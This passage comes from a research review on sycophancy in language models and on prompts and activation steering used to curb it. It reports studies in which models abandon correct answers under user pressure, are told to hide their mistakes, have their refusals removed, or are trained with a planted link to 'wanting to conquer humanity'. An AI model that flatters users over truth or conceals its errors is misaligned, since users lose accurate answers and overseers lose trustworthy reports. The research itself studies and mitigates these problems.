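The reference notes always supported the right answer, so a model that always followed the notes would have had a perfect updating rate. The test therefore can't show whether a model distinguishes good evidence from bad.

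### Prompts can make a model stubborn too

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that models often agree with a mistaken user for the same reason they accept other information in a prompt. They tested four frontier models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna) on questions the models could answer correctly. The models adopted a wrong answer more often when the prompt attributed it to an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than when the user suggested it. Telling the models that only an independent grader would see the answer made little difference, so the result is hard to explain as an attempt to please the user.

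If they are right, making a model defer less to users may also make it defer less to everyone else. Shapira and colleagues tried two system prompts that mentioned only the user. A gentle one began "Try to avoid being overly agreeable", and an assertive one told the model to put truthfulness above the user's approval. Both made models less likely to adopt answers from users and from reliable sources. The two drops correlated at 0.87 across the frontier models and at 0.90 on two open-weight models, where they also tested steering.

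The suggested answer was right in half of these questions and wrong in the other half, so a lower adoption rate reflects both avoided mistakes and missed corrections. The same is true of the models' normal behaviour. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer much less often than Sonnet 5 (21% compared with 78%), but it also rejected most of the same suggestions when they came from a credible source, including some that would have corrected its mistakes. Opus accepted 27% of the credible source's suggestions, while Sonnet accepted 98%.

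Shapira and colleagues tested whether sycophancy and updating from reliable sources share a mechanism. They set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that most supported sycophancy in an open-weight model. This reduced sycophancy, but it also reduced how far Llama-3.1-8B moved towards a correct answer from a reliable source, from 6.14 to 2.86 on a log-odds scale. When they instead chose the weights that most supported updating from reliable sources, 30% to 39% were the same as those chosen for sycophancy. The overlap with weights chosen for recalling facts was about 1%. This is good evidence that the two behaviours partly depend on the same components, at least in the two small models tested.

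The study also compared prompting directly with steering. The table shows how often the models gave in to users after answering a question correctly.

| Model and type of pressure | No intervention | Gentle prompt | Assertive prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, user states a view | 57.4% | 21.8% | 43.2% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, user objects to the answer | 84.7% | 25.1% | 46.7% | 83.2% |
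| Llama-3.1-8B, user gives an argument | 89.7% | 79.2% | 89.5% | 85.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, user states a view | 51.3% | 48.3% | 43.6% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, user objects to the answer | 38.1% | 31.9% | 35.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, user gives an argument | 72.1% | 70.1% | 75.0% | 66.4% |

Prompts worked much better than steering on Llama, but not consistently on Qwen. The steering was mild because the researchers applied it only at the last token of the prompt, not while the model wrote its answer.

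Both approaches lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, even when no user was applying pressure. Llama's accuracy fell from 62.4% to 37.2% with the gentle prompt and to 21.6% with steering. Qwen's accuracy fell much more with the prompts than with steering. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder test, barely changed for either model, so part of the TriviaQA loss may come from answers that were hedged or badly formatted.

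Steering against this factual kind of sycophancy also made another kind worse. Llama reversed its moral judgements under pressure 33% of the time without steering and 66% with it, while the two prompts lowered the rate to 18% and 14%. The vector more likely changed the moral judgements directly than moved the tendency from one form to the other, because steering had hardly reduced the factual form.

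### More selective steering

Ma and colleagues tried to separate the direction for yielding to pressure from the direction for accepting evidence. In their four models, the two had an average cosine similarity between 0.40 and 0.84, so steering against one usually moves the model back along the other too. One remedy is to subtract the part they share. Suppose the updating direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the yielding direction is (1, 0), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.6:

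new yielding direction = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

This new direction is at right angles to the updating direction, so steering against it reduces yielding without directly reducing updating, though later layers can still mix the two.

The results improved only a little. Ma and colleagues counted a setting as selective if yielding didn't rise and updating improved for both kinds of note. Of 36 settings, 5 were selective before the correction and 10 after it. The best result on Llama-3.1-8B lowered the yielding rate by 9.4 points (about five answers) and raised updating by 4.5 points (about three answers) for one kind of note and 1.5 points (about one answer) for the other. The researchers picked the best settings after seeing the results.

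Steering a few attention heads is another way to be selective, since heads control how much the model reads from the user's objection. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* trained a probe on each head to detect sycophantic answers, then steered the heads where the probes worked best. These heads attended unusually strongly to the user's expression of doubt. The table shows how often two models abandoned a correct answer on TruthfulQA after a user questioned it.

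| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Prompt to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Steering the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Steering selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |

Head steering reduced sycophancy more than the prompt did on both models. On Llama, a random direction also lowered the sycophancy rate by 9 points, so part of the improvement may come from disturbing the heads in any direction. The advantage shrank on other tests. On MMLU, head steering lowered Llama's rate from 63.9% to 58.8%, while the prompt lowered it to 58.3%.

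The same study's accuracy figures give a rough indication of whether steered models still correct their mistakes. Head steering raised the share of all questions on which Gemma changed a wrong answer to a right one from about 11% to 18%, while Llama's share went from about 12% to 11%. Steering therefore made the models stick to right answers without making them stick to wrong ones. But the user only expressed doubt in these conversations, so the test doesn't show whether the steered models would still change their answers when given evidence.

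Developers may not need a vector built for sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* tested ready-made vectors for the roles of skeptic, devil's advocate and judge on questions about philosophical opinions. On average, they changed the model's preference for the user's view 68% as much as a purpose-built sycophancy vector did on Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much on Qwen 3 32B. Choosing the steering strength still required examples of sycophancy.

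The purpose-built vector had only a modest effect to match, lowering Gemma's sycophancy rate by 8.9 points from 59.7%. The skeptic vector lowered it by 9.6 points. On Qwen, random vectors of the same length also reduced sycophancy, by widely varying amounts, so the 98% partly reflects how easily Qwen is disturbed. Steering towards the roles of scientist and contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but reducing it in Qwen required steering away from them.

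With the skeptic and judge vectors, Qwen still gave the correct fact in all 16 replies to eight true and eight false claims, as it did with the purpose-built vector and with no steering. This is weaker evidence of honest agreement than Buchan's test provides, because the grader checked only whether the correct fact appeared in the reply. A reply could pass even if it opened by disagreeing with a true claim and then repeated it.

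A developer can also steer both the prompt tokens and the response tokens. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on 300 questions. The paper measured the difference in sycophancy between telling the model to be sycophantic and telling it not to be. With the sycophantic instruction in place, steering the prompt tokens reduced sycophancy by 54.5% of that difference, steering the response tokens reduced it by 21.0%, and steering both reduced it by 74.9%. The effects were almost exactly additive, so steering the prompt and steering the response seem to work in different ways.

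By this measure, changing the instruction closes the whole gap, and the combined vectors closed about three quarters of it. They could still help counteract instructions that a developer can't remove. The researchers didn't test whether the model still agreed with users who were right.

### Honest prompts that ignore the user's feelings

The *FIGS* benchmark (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) similarly gives prompts two separate scores. One measures sycophancy, and the other measures "calibrated validation", which means acknowledging what users have shared without exaggerating it or taking decisions away from them. For example, if a user says that the Earth is flat and that friends have just humiliated them for believing it, a good reply says that the Earth is round and also acknowledges that the experience was painful.

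Another model plays the user for five messages, adapting its pushback to the tested model's replies. A judge model grades the whole conversation. On conversations it hadn't seen during development, its grades agreed reasonably well with those of human graders. A test with a single question would miss the 94% of sycophantic failures that came after the first reply.

With a baseline prompt, eight recent models failed on sycophancy in 26.2% to 64.4% of 390 scenarios. Seven of them failed on validation in at most 5.5% of 110 other scenarios. The eighth, Grok 4.6, was the least sycophantic but failed on validation in 26.4% of them.

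A prompt that told the models to put accuracy first greatly reduced sycophancy in all eight models. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 64.4% to 7.4% and GPT-6 Astra from 27.4% to 3.1%. But validation failures rose in every model, clearly in five of them. Gemini's went from 5.5% to 41.8%, and about half of the validation failures under this prompt were serious. In these failures, the models usually ignored what the user had shared or misrepresented it.

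The wording of that prompt doesn't explain the whole problem. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried a three-sentence accuracy prompt on a smaller set of scenarios, and validation failures rose in three of four models. Failures still rose in two models when the prompt explicitly allowed warmth.

A more detailed prompt did much better. It kept the instructions about holding a position under pressure but asked for proportionate warmth and told the model to acknowledge what users disclosed. The table shows sycophancy failures for the four models tested with this prompt.

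| Model | Baseline prompt | Accuracy prompt with warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |

With this warmer prompt, each model failed on validation in at most 2 of the 110 scenarios. The strict accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy by a further 5 to 18 points on these models, but under it they failed on validation in 8.2% to 41.8% of scenarios. The warmer prompt is the better choice for an assistant that talks to people about personal problems. Validation failures matter less in a program that only checks facts.

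Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted the warmer prompt by hand to do well on their own scoring rules, so it will probably help less elsewhere. Their result still shows that a model can become much less sycophantic without becoming cold.

FIGS also has a rule that models must change their position when the user supplies good evidence. None of the eight models broke it under either the baseline or the strict prompt. This seems to conflict with Shapira and colleagues' finding that anti-sycophancy prompts make models less willing to update, but the type of evidence probably explains the difference. In FIGS, a user might produce a verified message in which a colleague admits to missing a deadline on purpose, which leaves little room for doubt. Shapira and colleagues only told models that a reliable source preferred another answer. Anti-sycophancy prompts may therefore do most harm when the evidence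 is good but not conclusive, so it is worth testing them on such cases.

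## Which other behaviours change, and can this be foreseen or reduced?

Steering one behaviour usually changes many others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered about 50 behaviours one at a time in three open-weight models. Steering each one changed an average of 22 to 33 others, depending on the model. Developers can often predict whether a side effect will strengthen or weaken a behaviour, but they can't yet predict its size well. They can reduce side effects by steering only some tokens. Prompts also change behaviours they don't mention, including in commercial models.

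### Steering one behaviour and scoring 67

Researchers usually choose in advance a few side effects to measure, such as the eleven that Yang and colleagues used. Ong and colleagues instead listed 67 behaviours and scored them all every time they steered one. The list covers general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety, and includes behaviours such as asking clarifying questions, adding humour and detecting harmful intent.

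For each behaviour, they built a difference-of-averages vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at a middle layer of Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B or Qwen2.5-7B. They kept only the vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they were built for, which left 52 for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. They then found the widest range of strengths, from steering against the behaviour to steering towards it, that kept the text coherent.

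The models answered 96 prompts at five strengths within that range, four times each. The prompts included vague requests, broken code and messages from upset customers, so that most behaviours had a chance to appear. A judge model scored every answer on nearly all the behaviours from 1 to 4. The size of a side effect is

side effect of A on B = average change in B's score per unit of strength × width of the strength range

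If B's score rises by 5 points per unit and the range runs from −0.05 to 0.05, the side effect is 0.5 points.

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs had a statistically significant side effect. The typical side effect was small, a difference of 0.20 to 0.25 points between steering against a behaviour and steering towards it. Some were much larger, as in these examples from Gemma-3-4B.

| Steered behaviour | Behaviour that changed | Change in score |
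|---|---|---|
| Explaining policies clearly | Volunteering suggestions | +1.09 |
| Working towards a solution | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Answering only what was asked | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Adding security defences to code | Volunteering suggestions | +0.92 |
| Using analogies | Simplicity for beginners | +0.89 |

Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects come from the particular directions rather than from disturbing the model in general. A second judge model ranked the answers almost identically, but people may not agree with the judges on every behaviour. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and these ratings matched the judge's well enough to pass the study's test on only four behaviours.

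Most of the large side effects in the table involve longer, fuller answers. Across the whole data set, steering tends to make a model either more elaborate, with more suggestions, examples and step-by-step teaching, or more terse. This pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance on all three models. Differences in length explain at most 19% of the measured side effects, so the content changes too. The pattern comes from steering and not just from overlap between the scoring categories, because the strongest pattern in unsteered answers explains only 9% to 10% of the variance.

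A developer who steers an assistant's manner should therefore first check whether its answers have become fuller or barer. That check would still miss many side effects, because about half of the significant ones remained largely unchanged after Ong and colleagues removed the main pattern. On the Gemma models, most of the effect on safety behaviours was also outside that pattern.

### Why two similar vectors can have opposite effects

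One way to predict side effects is to compare the steering vectors for different behaviours. If two vectors point in similar directions, steering with one should also strengthen the other's behaviour. Developers have used cosine similarity, which measures how closely the directions match, to check whether a new vector might interfere with an existing behaviour.

Side effects can depend on which of two behaviours the developer steers. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. This may be because a thorough answer includes caveats, while an answer full of caveats may have less room for anything else. In 18% to 26% of the pairs where steering each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects went in opposite directions. Nearly all of these reversals held up when the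 researchers checked each half of the prompts separately.

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so neither it nor any other symmetric measure can predict a positive effect one way and a negative effect the other. In the tests, ordinary cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23%. The best version also differed between models, so a developer would have to measure the side effects before knowing which to use.

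Steering for harmless traits can weaken a model's safety behaviour, according to several studies that Ong and colleagues cite. Developers sometimes check for this risk by comparing a steering vector with the model's refusal direction. In the three models tested, vectors that were more similar to that direction did not have a more positive effect on refusal, so low similarity is not evidence that a vector is safe.

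### Forecasting a side effect without steering

Ong and colleagues' forecasting method uses a steering vector for the steered behaviour and a probe for the affected behaviour. The developer collects 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary answers, has a judge score them for all 67 behaviours, and records the activations both at the layer where steering would take place and four or five layers later.

The developer then trains a probe for each behaviour to predict the judge's score from the later activations. A separate linear map, W, learns to predict the later activations from the earlier ones. Applying W to a steering vector estimates what the vector will have become by the time it reaches the probe. The forecast is

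effect of steering A on B = (W × steering vector for A) · probe for B

Suppose the vector for thoroughness is (1, 0) and the vector for disclosing uncertainty is (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 0.6, which suggests that each will strengthen the other. Now suppose the layers between the steering and the probes double the second number, so the vectors arrive as (1, 0) and (0.6, 1.6). If the probe for uncertainty is (0.5, 1), steering towards thoroughness changes its reading by 0.5. If the probe for thoroughness is (1, −0.5), steering towards disclosing uncertainty changes its reading by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The forecast is therefore that steering towards thoroughness increases disclosure of uncertainty, but steering towards disclosure reduces thoroughness. Without the doubling, the second change would be 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2.

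To test the method, Ong and colleagues forecast the side effects of steering each behaviour without using that behaviour's measured results. They compared the predicted and measured rankings by rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect forecast. They included only target behaviours that the probes could detect reliably.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
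| Probe without the map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with the map | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying results from the most similar measured behaviour | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast was more accurate than cosine similarity but much less accurate than the data would allow. Copying from a similar behaviour worked better, but it requires a full set of measurements from about 128,000 steered answers per model. Including the behaviours that probes detect poorly lowered the forecast's correlations to between 0.22 and 0.30.

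The method was better at predicting the direction of side effects. For the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would strengthen or weaken 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. But cosine similarity scored 66% to 75% on its own largest predictions, and the difference could be due to chance. Cosine similarity can do this well because most pairs of behaviours affect each other in the same direction. The new method's clearer advantage is that it needs only a probe for the affected behaviour, so it also works for behaviours that the developer can't steer.

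The forecast can't predict how large a side effect will be. Listing the behaviours that react most to steering in general identified the largest effects more accurately than the forecast did. Of the largest 10% of effects, only about a fifth were among the 10% that the forecast ranked highest. For those it did identify, it predicted the direction correctly at least 90% of the time. A developer can therefore use the forecast to decide what to test first, but shouldn't skip a test because the forecast predicts no problem.

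The same calculation can help a developer choose between vectors, because the length of a vector after applying W gives a rough estimate of its total side effects. Ranking vectors by this length correlated with the measured total at 0.79 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.65 on Qwen, and at about 0.6 on both after adjusting for differences in steering strength. On Gemma-3-4B the result was too uncertain to rely on.

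### Bias, hallucination and harmful answers

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported early evidence of side effects from steering Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 SAE features related to social bias and politics. Turning up a feature that was active in discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10%, but also raised its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by about 22 points, while a feature about immigration increased them by only 4.

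Anthropic had labelled the features by the text that activated them, which doesn't reliably indicate what they do when turned up. Some broad effects were welcome. Features for neutrality and for considering multiple perspectives reduced all nine kinds of social bias tested, and the multiple-perspectives feature did so without lowering accuracy.

Siu and colleagues built SteeringSafety to measure such effects across models and methods. It uses 18 data sets to cover refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. They steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to reduce bias or hallucination. They also removed refusals, to test how easily the models' safety training fails. For each of five steering methods, they calculated two numbers:

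effectiveness = (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)² over the other behaviours)

If steering raises a score from 0.80 to 0.85, it closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score of 1, so its effectiveness is 0.25. If two other scores change by +6 and −8 points, entanglement is about 7 points. Entanglement counts improvements as much as losses, so it can be high even when steering hasn't made the model worse overall.

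Steering against bias had little effect, closing less than 20% of the gap even when it worked. It also changed hallucination rates unpredictably on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B. One version of steering made Qwen rely less on stereotypes when answering questions but agree more with toxic statements about demographic groups.

Results for hallucination depended heavily on the model. Two methods made Llama-3.1-8B about 50% more accurate on questions about Wikipedia facts, but no method helped Gemma or Qwen much on that test. Steering models to stick to a supplied text also changed their political answers, moving Gemma to the left and Llama to the right. Across the benchmark, hallucination steering shifted political answers by as much as 28% to the left and 25% to the right. One such intervention also made Llama answer more harmful requests, show more explicit bias and do worse on moral questions.

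Removing refusals made the models more sycophantic and affected nearly everything else Siu and colleagues measured. Scores on moral questions fell by up to 26%. Llama also became much more biased, but Qwen's bias hardly changed, so a model that answers harmful requests doesn't necessarily become more prejudiced.

Steering changed reasoning scores by less than 2 points on average, whichever behaviour it targeted. The tests were multiple-choice, so they may have missed damage to written solutions.

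### Steering only where it is needed

Rejecting settings that disturb ordinary answers can reduce side effects. Siu and colleagues discarded any combination of layer and strength that changed the next-token probabilities on everyday requests by more than a set amount. Without this filter, steering had stronger effects on refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled.

They also tried conditional steering, which compares a prompt's activations with a reference vector and steers only if the two are similar enough. For refusal, this was as effective as unfiltered steering and caused about as little entanglement as the filtered version. It worked poorly for bias because questions about bias look much like ordinary requests, so the method often steered when it shouldn't have.

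*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* applies the same idea to individual tokens. The researchers trained a classifier to separate activations from honest and dishonest answers, or from compassionate and dismissive ones. The classifier gives a direction d and a boundary m. For each token, the program measures how far the activation h extends along d, as p = h · d. If p is at or above m, it leaves the token alone. If p is below m, it makes one of two edits:

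move to a target: h′ = h + (s − p)d

mirror: h′ = h + 2α(m − p)d

The target s is a value typical of honest or compassionate answers. With α = 1, the mirror method moves the token as far above the boundary as it was below it. The table compares both methods with ordinary steering that adds 3 to every token, using a boundary of 2 and a target of 5.

| Starting position | Add 3 | Move to target | Mirror |
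|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.8 | 4.8 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

Fixed-strength steering moves the last token even though it was already on the correct side of the boundary. The middle token was barely below the boundary, and the target method changes it a lot while the mirror method hardly changes it.

Researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that told it to hide its mistakes or brush off upset users, then used steering to counteract them. All three methods worked about equally well at their best settings. Honesty scores reached roughly 62 to 77 out of 100, with coherence between 87 and 89, and compassion scores reached 71 to 78, with coherence between 87 and 95. Fixed-strength steering was harder to set up because small changes in layer or strength made it much worse.

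The methods differed more in their side effects. The mirror method did the least damage on MMLU and on two tests of open-ended answers, while fixed-strength steering lowered scores even at its best settings. The target method had trouble on Llama because the model's honesty boundary put ordinary text on the wrong side, but this did not recur on Qwen3.6-27B. A developer could check for this problem in advance by running ordinary text through the model and counting the tokens the method would edit.

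The three methods also had different side effects in long conversations. In 20 conversations of five turns, another copy of the model questioned the steered Llama about a failure it had been told to conceal. In 40 conversations of ten turns, the copy played someone in distress. All three methods kept the model honest in the first test and compassionate in the second throughout. But with fixed-strength steering, coherence declined over the ten-turn conversations, and the model repeated itself most in both tests. The mirror method caused the least repetition, and in the five-turn test the amount was close to that of the unsteered honest model.

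The same honesty vector worked in different situations. In a game where some players must lie to win, steering the liars with the target method raised their opponents' win rate from 49% to 95%. The steering succeeded, but the result also means a developer shouldn't leave it on for a task that requires bluffing. Ong and colleagues scored a wide range of other behaviours, but this study did not, so selective steering may still have side effects that its tests missed.

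### Prompts have side effects too

Telling a model to be friendly can make it less professional. Cho, Yuan and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with prompts for 13 common styles in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026). They generated answers with and without each style instruction, kept their lengths similar, and had a judge model pick the answer that showed more of a given style. If an instruction doesn't affect that style, each answer should win about half the time.

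For 55.8% of the pairs of different styles, the win rate differed from 50% by at least 10 points and by more than chance would explain. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's friendly answers seemed more professional than its neutral ones in only 37.6% of comparisons. Many of the other changes were harmless or welcome, since friendly answers also tended to be more polite and empathetic. The 55.8% can't be compared directly with Ong and colleagues' 33% to 50%, because a judge who must pick a winner can turn a slight but consistent difference into a high win rate.

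Other tests also found that prompts have side effects. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) asked models to rewrite texts with changes to qualities such as reading difficulty and formality, and found severe side effects in every model. More detailed prompts helped only slightly. In preliminary tests on abortion and immigration, Anthropic found that prompts were about as prone to off-target effects as feature steering.

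Cho and colleagues also tried to undo the strongest unexpected side effects with prompting, steering and two kinds of fine-tuning. These methods often restored the lost style but commonly weakened the one the prompt had asked for, probably because the same words affect both. For example, a casual greeting makes an answer friendlier and less professional, so removing it reverses both changes.

A model can also learn an arbitrary link between two behaviours. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on documents about fictional characters, each with two distinctive behaviours. They then prompted or steered the model towards one behaviour and measured how often the other appeared. They repeated the steering after removing the part of the steering vector that pointed in the second behaviour's direction.

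| Targeted behaviour | Untargeted behaviour | Prompt | Steering | Steering without the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 56% | up to 60% | up to 70% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity | 47% | up to 90% | up to 80% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | 45% | up to 70% | up to 60% |

Neither prompting nor steering produced the second behaviour in the model without this fine-tuning. The steering figures are the best results from many layers and strengths, while the prompt figures are averages over three prompts, so comparing them doesn't show that steering changes other behaviours more than prompting does. Removing the overlap between the two vectors made little difference, which is further evidence that comparing or separating vectors doesn't reliably prevent side effects.

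Hahm and colleagues created these links deliberately, and it isn't known how often ordinary training creates similar ones. But the fine-tuned model never showed the second behaviour until they prompted, steered or trained it towards the first. A developer who tests a model before adding a system prompt or steering vector could therefore miss a side effect that the prompt or vector triggers.
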